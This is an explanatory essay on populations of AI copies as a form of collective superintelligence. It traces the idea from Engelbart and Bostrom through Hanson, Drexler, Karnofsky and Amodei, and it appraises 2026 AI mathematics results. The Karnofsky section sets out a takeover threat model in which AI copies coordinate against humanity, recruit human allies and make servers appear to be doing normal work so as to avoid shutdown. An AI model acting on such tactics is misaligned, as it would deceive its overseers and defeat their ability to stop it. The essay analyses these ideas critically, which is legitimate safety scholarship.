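# Populations of AI agents as a form of collective superintelligence

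## How did the imagined collective change from networked people to copies of an AI?

Collective superintelligence is a hypothetical form of intelligence in which many lesser minds, working together, far outperform any mind or organisation that exists today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), though the idea is older. Early writers imagined groups of people, such as a research team with good computers, a profession, and later everyone on the internet. From the 1990s, some authors began to imagine members made of software, which could be copied. Since about 2020, writers have usually imagined the members as AI agents, many of them copies of a single trained system.

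In AI, a *model* is a trained neural network, stored as a file of numbers called weights that can be copied exactly. An *instance* (or copy) is one running use of a model. When two people question the same chatbot at the same time, two instances reply, both using the same weights. Their replies differ mostly because of *context*, the text and other data available to an instance while it runs, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has supplied. An *agent* is an instance that has tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, and works on a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

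A firm with a thousand contracts to check could start a thousand agents and put one contract in the context of each. The agents would all have exactly the same training, but each would have information about only its own contract unless someone set up a way for them to exchange messages. No human workforce has ever combined identical abilities with separate information in this way.

### Bostrom's definition

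Bostrom defines collective superintelligence, according to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, as a large number of lesser minds that together do far better than any cognitive system in existence today, and do so in many broad areas of thought. A group that excels at only one thing, such as a weather service, is too narrow to qualify. The system must also far outperform existing companies, governments and scientific fields, not just any single person, because these are cognitive systems too. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that corporations fall short, even though they are strong cases of collective intelligence. Bostrom also set the early twenty-first century as the baseline for comparison, so a civilisation that kept improving its institutions could in principle become a collective superintelligence without anyone inventing a new kind of mind.

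In a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a society with more collective intelligence is not necessarily better off or wiser. Wisdom here means roughly the ability to get the important things right.

The book compares the collective form with two others. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, another EA Forum entry, by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual analogy is the gap between people and other animals. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary that an online reading group discussed in 2014, adds that the collective form does best on tasks that break into parts its members can work on in parallel. It can be improved by adding more intellects or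 organising them better. Bostrom thought each form could eventually produce the others, so all three could do the same things in the long run, even though they differ in what they can do directly.

*Superintelligence 5* distinguishes speed from numbers using the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one, depending on how much their luck varied and whether they found a clever way to split the search. A group also spends effort on communication, and none of its members gets faster, so a fast mind can apparently do whatever a comparable group can. The summary offers diversity as one counterexample, because people in a group bring different knowledge and approaches. This advantage may not hold, since a single fast mind could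 try varied approaches one after another.

Collectives also differ in how tightly their members are integrated. Bostrom's example of a loosely integrated collective is a planet with Earth's present communications technology and a million times its population. Its people would be no cleverer than we are, but it would have vastly more scientists. As integration increases, the members gradually merge until it makes more sense to speak of one mind. Bostrom used the same contrast when he asked whether the internet could ever become more than "the backbone of a loosely integrated collective superintelligence" and house a single, unified intellect.

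### People joined by networks

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a practical programme for the human version in his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He proposed developing computers, working methods and training together to raise people's capacity to deal with complex problems. He later extended this aim to groups, whose ability to solve problems together he called their "collective IQ". His 1968 demonstration showed two people in different places working on one document over linked screens. The members of this collective are colleagues connected by a shared working medium.

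In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, expected greater-than-human intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030. He listed several ways it might happen, including the construction of an AI and the possibility that large computer networks and their users might together "wake up". Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building an AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. The projects he suggested were quite modest. They included local networks that would make a team more effective than its members, with rules of procedure to separate people's expertise from their egos and keep the group focused on the task. He proposed regarding such a group as a "combination organism". The internet was the fastest-moving project, and Vinge described it as a data processor with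 millions of humanly intelligent agents, by which he meant people.

From the mid-1990s Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, developed the largest version of the idea, the global brain. A Medley of Potpourri (2025) summarises its proponents' view that the internet increasingly ties its users into a single information-processing system, part of a nervous system for the planet. As the network stores more information and takes over coordination from traditional organisations, it comes to play the role of a brain. In their view, the intelligence emerges from the interactions among the parts rather than from any particular person, company or computer, so nobody can command it.

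In all these proposals, the number of members is largely fixed. Numbers matter because many people already exist, each with knowledge the others lack, and the gains have to come from connecting them better. Bostrom takes a similar view of networks and organisations as a route to superintelligence. According to *SRG 4*, an earlier summary from the same reading group, he had in mind better communication channels, better-aligned incentives, less bureaucratic failure, and mechanisms for pooling information.

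Bostrom took this route seriously but expected it to be gradual, since organisations already improve a little at a time. According to the summary, most of the routes probably end in machine superintelligence anyway. Even Bostrom's discussion of the internet waking up leans that way. In a passage excerpted on organism.earth, he calls it at least conceivable that a web-based cognitive system with abundant computing power, lacking one crucial ingredient, could "blaze up with superintelligence" once the ingredient arrived. He describes the network's computers as the source of the intelligence and no longer mentions its users.

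The reading group noticed the same shift. One commenter on *SRG 4* doubted that organisations could become much more superintelligent than they already are. Another replied that a team of humans with better and better AI has no upper limit. Someone answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* argued at greater length about whether adding people helps at all. One participant had compared four lists of significant advances with the growth of science, and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of journals, and presumably of scientists, rose by about as much, so by those figures total recognised output stayed flat. The participant blamed the way science is organised, arguing that attention within a field is limited, so as the field grows, the number of researchers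 whose papers are widely read grows much more slowly. Others thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had done experiments on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said the prize-winning first paper needed little more than a sample, a substrate and a few wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment in the same area required stacking two immaculate sheets with a layer of boron nitride between them, wiring up the stack, and then destroying the substrate underneath.

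The figures were one person's unpublished count, and nobody in the thread had data that could separate the explanations. The difference matters for AI because agents that read everything a field publishes might ease a shortage of attention, but if the remaining problems are just harder, extra agents will face the same difficulty as extra people.

### Copied brains

The economist Robin Hanson was among the first to work out in detail what happens when the members of a collective are copies. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) asks what would follow if scientists learned to reproduce a particular person's brain in software before anyone learned to design an AI. Building such an "upload" would require a good model of each small unit of the brain and a map of how the units connect. It would not require a theory of how the whole brain thinks, just as a programmer can move software to a new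 machine without understanding its design. The upload would act like the original person. A technician could copy its state to a second computer while the first upload kept running, which would create two minds that started out identical and diverged as their experiences differed.

A copied upload needs no childhood or professional training, so the population can grow as fast as factories can make hardware, provided somebody pays. Hanson considered a contract lawyer who is indifferent to having more people like herself around. She agrees to be copied if the copy would find its life worth living on its expected wages, even after repaying a loan for its new brain and body. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Only a few such lawyers are needed to push wages close to the lowest level that any of them will accept, and by then a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of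 one person. Training becomes something like software development, with a large initial cost that the copies recover by selling their labour for more than it costs to run them.

This collective is closer to an economy than to a team. Its members have a common origin, but Hanson did not assume that this would prevent conflict: some families of copies might be very loyal, while others fought constantly. Groups of people who work well together might copy themselves as a unit, making "team families". Hanson also noted that a large family of copies has less diversity of thought than the same number of strangers, which would be a disadvantage in trades that reward creativity. In contract law the sameness could be an advantage, because a large number of standardised workers can build a reputation together.

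Hanson returned to the scenario at length in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for "emulation". In the book, the copies of one original human form a clan. Short-lived copies called spurs do much of the work. They split off to do a job and then end or retire.

Six years earlier, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman had asked what a population could gain if its members accepted being deleted. He noted that human productivity varies a lot with fatigue, distraction and boredom. A group of emulations could save a worker's state at its peak, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour or so. Experiments in education could bring larger gains. The group could put thousands or millions of copies through different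 kinds of teaching, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest to free up hardware.

Self-interested copies would object to all this, so Shulman considered superorganisms, groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for common aims. Shared, stable values hold such a group together, and deletion also keeps those values stable. The group can exhaustively test the loyalties of an emulation's saved state by staging situations and inspecting the software directly. If each copy made from that state is deleted after a limited time, its values have little chance to change.

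Shulman argued that such an arrangement would not need many volunteers. Some people would see deleting a copy and replacing it with one from the night before as no worse than waking up with no memory of an evening out. Others might put a cause above their own survival, as some soldiers do. In his argument, competition would then favor their copies. Once wages have fallen to the cost of renting hardware, a lineage that is even slightly more productive can outbid the others for computers, and emulations that look after themselves can no longer afford to run.

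A government could turn these numbers into political power by staffing its army, civil service and police with billions of copies of one saved state, without any ideological drift. If necessary, it could have one official for every other resident. Shulman saw that a government could use this to uphold a liberal constitution or to build a permanent tyranny. Rival states could also form joint inspection teams from copies loyal to each side to police a treaty that neither would otherwise trust. In a grimmer example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and a first strike would wipe out the victim but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attackers. This would be a catastrophe for a society of self-concerned individuals, but a superorganism would treat the loss as ordinary deletion and replace its members as new hardware came online.

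In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson called the paper an auxiliary argument for the Singularity Institute's thesis that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. But the reasoning does not depend on scanned brains, and Shulman applied it to intelligent programs in general at a January 2010 seminar, announced in the Oxford Martin School's *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010). Each new conversation with a chatbot now starts from the same saved weights and then ends, and the awkward step of recruiting a person who approves of this has largely gone. The stability of values is less certain, because Shulman's guarantee came from short working lives. An agent that runs for weeks and adds to its own notes has more time to diverge from the other copies.

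### A collection of services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, proposed a collective made up of AI services rather than people. In the late 2010s, AI companies sold translation, speech recognition and image recognition as separate products. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that superintelligence could arrive as a growing range of such services, until they covered practically every task. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new ones, because AI development itself divides into tasks such as interpreting a request, suggesting an implementation, testing it and upgrading it. When AI does most of that work, the technology as a whole improves itself, although no single system rewrites its own code.

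The members here are systems with bounded tasks, connected by engineering rather than loyalty, as when one program calls another. Variety matters more than the number of members, since the collection is general only if its services can together do everything, including building any service that is missing. Copies are still useful. Drexler pointed out that an AI system, unlike a person, need not exist continuously and can start up on demand. Many copies in use can also feed one central learning process. For example, a developer of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and send the improvements to every car.

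Drexler was arguing against a habit in AI safety writing of treating any group of advanced AI agents as effectively one agent with one goal. A rational agent in the economist's sense acts as though it maximised a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. There is no standard way to combine several agents' utility functions into one, and game theory has many cases in which rational agents reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another possible outcome. Service providers can compete for a task or criticise one another's proposals, and a client can consult one of them without the rest. Drexler conceded that people could combine services into a unified agent, and that evolutionary pressures might produce one that nobody intended.

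Specialisation has held up less well than the rest of Drexler's proposal. One general model now translates, writes software and answers legal questions, and people use it for most of the tasks that were separate products in his starting examples. But people do run most AI agents today by starting a system for a bounded task and shutting it down when the task is done.

### Outnumbering humanity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, that AIs could be dangerous because of their numbers. The usual argument had been that an AI far cleverer than people would invent weapons, break into computer systems or manipulate everyone who might stop it. Karnofsky set that possibility aside and supposed that AI would only reach human level, able to do whatever a person can do when working remotely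 from a computer.

The argument is that developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first one will already own enough hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky took figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of human-level AI by comparison with brains and other biological processes, and assumed that the system arrives around 2036. On those assumptions, the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and research ways to use it more efficiently, which would allow even more copies to run.

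Karnofsky concluded that a population of that size, with human skills and aims opposed to ours, would threaten civilisation even if none of its members was a genius. His essay compares it to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

Karnofsky asks the reader to assume that AI systems, for some weird reason, coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then considers whether they could succeed. Given that assumption, he answers the obvious objections. People could switch off the servers, but the AIs might recruit human allies to rent property for them, or make a company's machines appear to be doing their normal work. A balance of power between AIs in different hands would not help if the AIs sided with one another. That last answer depends on the assumption that they coordinate. If the copies at one company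 worked against the copies at another, the total number of AIs in the world would be a poor guide to who would win.

Vinge had asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever produce a human insight. The same doubt applies to a million dogs. It does not apply to Karnofsky's human-level AIs, since each copy can already do a skilled person's job, and large groups of skilled people have built everything the copies would be up against. In a 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Karnofsky called the prospect a "population explosion", the term Hanson had used for uploads in 1994.

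### One training run, many copies

Running many copies of an AI was only a supposition until large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, made it ordinary practice. To train such a model, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust its weights until it predicts its training text well, and then continue until it also does useful tasks well. This takes an enormous amount of computing, but it happens once and leaves the developer with a file. Producing an answer from that file takes a minute fraction of the computing used in training. Any number of servers can load the file at the same time, and each can handle many contexts at once. The machines that trained the model can also switch to running it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this part of his definition of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects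 the resources that trained the model to be able to run millions of instances of it.

The economics of AI copies are close to what Hanson expected of upload labour, with a large initial cost and cheap copies after it. In other respects, a language model is quite unlike an upload. It has learned from the writing of millions of people rather than from one person's career, so a single copy can turn from tax law to organic chemistry without retraining. It also works in ordinary language, so one instance can leave a written note for another, and a human supervisor can read it.

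Ordinary use doesn't change the copies' weights, so whatever a copy learns stays in its own context and is lost with that context unless someone saves it. A human employee gets slightly better at the job by solving a problem, but neither the copy that finds a solution nor the other copies will have it the next day unless someone adds it to their contexts or trains the model again. Unlike staff training, retraining reaches every later copy at once.

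In May 2020, Richard Ngo's post *AGIs as collectives* applied Bostrom's term to groups of copied AIs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly the level of one person across most cognitive tasks.) By June 2026, the idea was part of research planning at Google DeepMind. The company's report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) counts large collectives of AI agents as one of four pathways from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), and notes that growing computing power will let developers run more and more instances. It describes ASI as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Bostrom had likewise compared the collective form with existing groups as well as individuals.

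### What the copies kept and what they lost

People still imagine the collective dividing labour, and still hope it will gain from numbers, now that its members are copies of an AI. A collective can be improved by adding intellects or by organising them better. People who hoped to connect existing humans could really only do the second, but with copies, intellects can be added by paying for more computers. A job still has to be split into parts that fit together afterwards, and a search for one fact on the internet is as hard to divide among ten copies as among ten people.

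Copies should be able to work together better than people in some respects. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom expected that duplicates could have well-aligned goals and that some kinds of AI could share memories. *SRG 4* reports that he thought downloading from one human brain to another was probably infeasible, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Copies of one model represent concepts in the same way because their weights are the same, but most agents today still pass each other text, much as people do.

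The clearest loss in the change from networked people to copies of an AI is diversity. It was the only advantage that *Superintelligence 5* allowed a group might have over a single fast mind, and copies of one model start with none. Ten copies given the same question and context are likely to share a blind spot. Giving them different contexts and roles restores some diversity, as does mixing models from different developers, but how much has to be measured. Hanson's example of contract lawyers still suggests that the loss should matter least in work where clients want the same competent answer every time.

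Some writers still include people in the collective. In lectures at the University of Lisbon, Schneider (2024) describes a global brain in which humans and AI systems belong to the same network, and opens with H. G. Wells's vision of an "all-human cerebrum" that holds the whole of human memory. In a talk for the Berkman Klein Center, *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For*, the economist Glen Weyl argues that the real superintelligences already surround us, in the form of religions, corporations, markets and democracies. Weyl uses the word more loosely than Bostrom, who does not count existing institutions as superintelligences. Weyl is interested in how people, together with their machines and surroundings, could become a superintelligence that is aware of itself.

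The public internet is no longer the collective's medium. Heylighen and Vinge saw the network as the body of the collective, open to anyone with a connection and controlled by nobody. Copies of a model mostly run in data centres and exchange messages over private links. In Karnofsky's scenario, they use the internet to reach the outside world. Nobody could own a global brain, but a company that runs a million copies of its own model decides how many there are and what they work on, and it can quickly stop them all as long as they remain on its servers.

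## What does "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" claim?

The best-known description of a population of AI copies comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do. Before discussing AI's consequences, Amodei specified the level of ability he had in mind by listing six properties of "powerful AI". He preferred that term to AGI, which he found imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. He summarized the six properties as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

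### One system and many copies

Four of the six properties describe a single system. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems or write a difficult program from scratch. It can do anything a person working remotely can do, such as browsing the internet, watching videos, ordering materials and giving people instructions. It can work on a task unsupervised for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

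The other two properties describe a population. The computers that trained the model can run millions of instances of it, and each instance takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or all work together "in the same way humans would collaborate". Amodei added that some groups of copies might be fine-tuned (trained further on narrower material) for particular tasks. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so those copies would no longer be identical to the rest.

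The speed in the fifth property is that of a single copy. Amodei based it on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Larger models tend to run more slowly, but better chips speed them up, and up to 2024 the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

The definition therefore combines Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, since it describes very able minds running fast in large numbers. This makes it hard to tell which of the three a prediction depends on. If a million copies found a cure for a disease, for example, a single copy might have found the same cure given more time. Bostrom also defined the collective form by what the whole group achieves, whereas Amodei lists the members' abilities and number, so he has to argue separately for what they would achieve.

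### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei rejected two extreme answers. One is that a country of geniuses would transform the world within seconds or days. The other is that data and social obstacles already set the pace of progress, so extra intelligence would add very little. To find a position between them, he borrowed the economic concept of the marginal return to labour, which is the extra output from adding a little more labour while everything else stays the same. This return depends on what is scarce, since an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots. Amodei proposed asking, similarly, how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

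He listed five factors that could hold back a very intelligent system:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **A need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
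- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, the rules for clinical trials, and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

Some of these limits loosen with time. An AI could not make a mouse age faster, but it might develop a cell culture that researchers could use instead, or help build a bigger accelerator. Amodei expected the limits to constrain AI heavily at first, and AI to find ways around more of them later. He thought AI would probably build better AI, but that this would affect the rest of science less than people might imagine, because the other limits would remain.

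In this argument, "intelligence" covers both how smart each AI is and how many there are. Amodei introduces the idea by asking what being smarter would achieve, but he also relies on having a very large number of geniuses. Adding copies does not make any of them smarter. Testing a thousand candidate drugs depends mostly on how many AIs are available. A proof that requires one difficult idea may need a better mathematician, and a thousand more of the same ability could all fail to find it. His biology argument needs high returns to both ability and numbers.

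### Why many discoveries could happen at once

Amodei, who trained as a scientist and worked in biology, wrote that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive much of the field's progress, arguably more than half. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes.

He gave several reasons to think that more talented researchers would make such discoveries faster. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects were often small and nobody thought them promising, so more than money seems to have been missing.

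Amodei judged that many discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another. The number of copies matters for this reason, since researchers could pursue hundreds of these discoveries at the same time. Other discoveries have to wait, because a biologist may need one to make the tool for the next. Suppose one discovery needs four animal experiments in a row, each lasting six months. It will take two years even if a million copies work on it. But two hundred unrelated discoveries of this kind will also take two years, as long as there are enough laboratories to run the experiments side by side.

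From this Amodei inferred that powerful AI could make the key discoveries at least ten times as fast, so that biology and medicine would advance by 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10. He called the result a "compressed 21st century". He was open to as much as 1,000 years of progress in the same period, yet very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year. These views are consistent if the main obstacle is a delay at the start, even though 1,000 years of progress in ten years averages 100 years per year. Nobody can skip the first few rounds of experiments, but there may be no fixed limit on how many projects can go through them at the same time.

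Clinical trials add further delay. Amodei blamed much of their length on drugs that barely work, since it takes a large study to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He thought a transformation within five to ten years was still quite possible, even with a delay of about a year for a drug that works well.

The argument's weakest claim is that the discoveries were independent of one another. Amodei judged this from experience and did not count how many past discoveries had needed an earlier one. Repeated success by the same people is ambiguous evidence of skill, since a scientist with one famous result can more easily get money and staff for the next. If skill does explain it, that supports having better researchers more clearly than having more of them. Copying could provide both, because a developer that had trained one exceptional AI biologist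 could run a million copies of it. Those copies would still need more laboratories, animals and, eventually, patients.

### The country as a security problem

In January 2026, Amodei repeated the definition word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* and used it to discuss danger. He asked readers to imagine that a literal country of geniuses appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027, with 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. This country could take ten cognitive actions for every one the rest of the world took. He then asked what the national security adviser of a major state should worry about.

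Amodei's adviser has five worries. The country might have hostile aims of its own. It might follow anyone's instructions, making it "a country of mercenaries" that terrorists could use. A dictator or a company might use it to take power. Even a peaceful country could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth. The rapid changes that followed could also destabilise the world in ways that are hard to foresee. Amodei thought a competent official might describe such a country as the most serious threat in a century, and perhaps ever.

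Amodei imagines the country's members dividing a shared project among software, cyber operations, research on physical technologies, relationship building and statecraft. He thinks the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Karnofsky had assumed that the AIs would act together against humanity, whereas Amodei spends much of his essay on whether they would choose to.

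Amodei warned that the comparison is imperfect because the geniuses could have a very wide range of motives, from complete obedience to something strange and alien. In a human population of 50 million, citizens would differ from one another across that range. If the geniuses are copies of one model, the range may instead describe how one possible country differs from another, because every copy has the tendencies that training put into the weights. The copies could still behave differently from one another. Amodei rejects the common assumption that a model pursues one narrow goal, and writes that models inherit many humanlike motives from their training text and can show different personalities in different circumstances.

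By June 2026 Amodei was using the phrase mainly as the name of a milestone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) expected a country of geniuses if AI kept improving with computing power for only another year or two. He contrasted this with the several years that the US Congress can take to act. He also proposed that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to pass technical tests and audits, and that the authorities should be able to block the release of an unsafe model. A regulator can learn something about every copy of a model by testing one, just as approval of an aircraft design covers all the planes built to it, but would need separate tests for what large numbers of copies do when they work together.

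### Wolf's objection

In March 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, replied in *The Einstein AI model* that we would get "a country of yes-men on servers" if AI continued on its current course. Wolf wrote that he had always been an excellent student who could predict exam questions. But as a doctoral researcher he found that he was mediocre, because he struggled to invent anything that was not already in a book or to doubt what he had learned. He thought people were wrong to picture Einstein as just a better version of a very good student.

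Wolf agreed with Amodei that rare breakthroughs account for most scientific progress, but they disagreed about what produces them. Wolf thought the decisive skill was asking a question that nobody else had thought of or dared to ask, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. Amodei took the 25-year delay with CRISPR as a sign that biology lacked people good at making connections, while Wolf took it as a case in which researchers had to question the accepted idea of what CRISPR was for. He thought AI companies were neither training nor testing their models to do this. The leading tests of the time consisted of very hard questions with definite answers.

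Wolf applied the same standard to games. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised expert Go players with an unusual 37th move in a game against a champion. Wolf considered the move an outstanding answer to a question set by the rules, but thought the equivalent of an Einstein-level breakthrough would be inventing a game as good as Go. He expected AI to soon produce a mathematical proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said this would not meet his standard either. Meeting it in mathematics would take something like finding a link between unrelated fields and proposing a new area of research based on it.

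If Wolf is right, adding copies may not help much, because a million excellent students could all accept what the textbook says. More copies would help if each had a small chance of doubting the textbook, since a few of the million then would. But someone would have to tell the correct doubts from the mistaken ones.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Wolf wrote that language models had not yet created new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, and were mostly filling gaps between things people already knew. That was still a fair description of much of their mathematics in August 2026. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) sorted the advances into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, and new uses of known techniques on existing problems.

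On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were solved fully and another 27% in special cases. Only 78 of the results, or 21%, were counterexamples. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with unreleased Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

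djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had fallen. In the six months to early December, 32 of the top 100 had been resolved. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI was not relying on them more than people do.

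Some of the solutions also connect distant fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" and called those solutions "deeply creative". These solutions are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only fill gaps, although the trick came from a person.

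Wolf's main claim still holds, because people had already posed every one of these problems, and solving them is little evidence of whether an AI would have thought of them. But a long proof requires its author to pose many smaller questions, and a good answer can suggest new ones. The Decoder reports that one week after an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry from 1946, human researchers adapted the model's method to disprove another major conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understand the ideas in them will find new things to do with those ideas.

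The October results are better evidence that individual agents can do the work of geniuses than that many agents can work together as a country. OpenAI said that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary computing per result, very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out teams of 10,000 agents. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and made headway on fewer than one in ten. This fits the part of Amodei's sixth property in which copies work separately on unrelated tasks, but hardly tests the part in which they collaborate.

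Mathematics is also the field where Amodei's five limits matter least. Proving a theorem does not require waiting for cells to grow, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. If his framework is right, progress should come sooner in mathematics than in biology, as it has.

### Who asks the questions, and who tests the answers

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests Wolf's objection more closely. The researchers gave 26 language models the background and research puzzle from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but left out the papers' hypotheses. The models proposed their own, which 6,749 of the papers' authors rated. Ordinary chat models produced very similar ideas, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced much more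 varied ones. But every model was less likely than the papers' authors to propose a null hypothesis, the claim that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. Bao and colleagues suspect this is because scientists seldom publish such findings, so few appear in the models' training data.

This failing is narrower than the one Wolf described but of the same kind, because suggesting that an expected effect does not exist is a simple way to disagree. The study is a limited test of originality, partly because the models received a puzzle that a scientist had already chosen. The raters also preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new, so they might have given a low score to an idea as original as Copernicus's.

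In practice, scientists and AI both contribute research ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When looking for a direction to explore, the scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. When working on a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked for criticism or improvements. The study describes how scientists chose to use ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what the model would do with more freedom.

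Science may not be short of ideas. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. As computation gets easier, delays move to physical experiments and checking results.

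This is what one would expect from Amodei's list of limits, and it changes how to read Wolf's complaint. A laboratory with a growing backlog of untested ideas will not benefit much from more ideas unless they are better than the ones it already has. The survey also gives Wolf some support, because the scientists reported a tilt towards safer questions.

The backlog does not refute Amodei's forecast. The scientists were using AI as an assistant, while the virtual biologist he describes designs experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents new methods of measurement. Such a system might clear some of the backlog itself. How much it could clear depends on the cause of the backlog. If people lack time to read and judge what AI produces, more copies could take over part of the judging. If the experiments are slow, more copies can only choose better experiments or find ways to avoid them.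 *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that agents in Google's Co-Scientist debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, but experts still chose which ones got laboratory time.

A small study shows the shortage of human attention. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), three teams worked with AI assistants under time pressure, and all three found that output arrived faster than they could evaluate it. Of 33 logged exchanges with the AI, they marked one as accepted and recorded no decision on 27. People in a hurry may stop keeping records, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

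### How far the comparison with a country holds

The comparison does convey scale, because most people find it easier to think about a foreign country of 50 million brilliant people than about a data centre full of chips.

The comparison to a country is less helpful for understanding how the members relate to one another. Citizens have separate histories, families and property, and much of politics consists of settling conflicts between their interests. Copies of a model share one history until training ends and may have no separate interests at all, and their operator chooses how many exist.

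It is also unclear who makes the country's decisions. In the adviser's first worry, the country is a single actor with its own intentions. In the mercenary case, the copies work for whoever gives them instructions, and in the dictator case, one person commands them all. The same 50 million copies could be arranged in any of these ways and still have all six properties.

The definition covers collaboration only in the phrase about working together as humans would. Human collaboration relies on pay, contracts, reputations and managers, many of which exist because people have different interests and cannot read one another's minds. Copies might need fewer of these arrangements, but they would still have to divide the work, share what they learned and notice one another's mistakes. Amodei assumes in his essays that a million geniuses could do this.

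## How many copies could run, and what do forecasts expect them to do?

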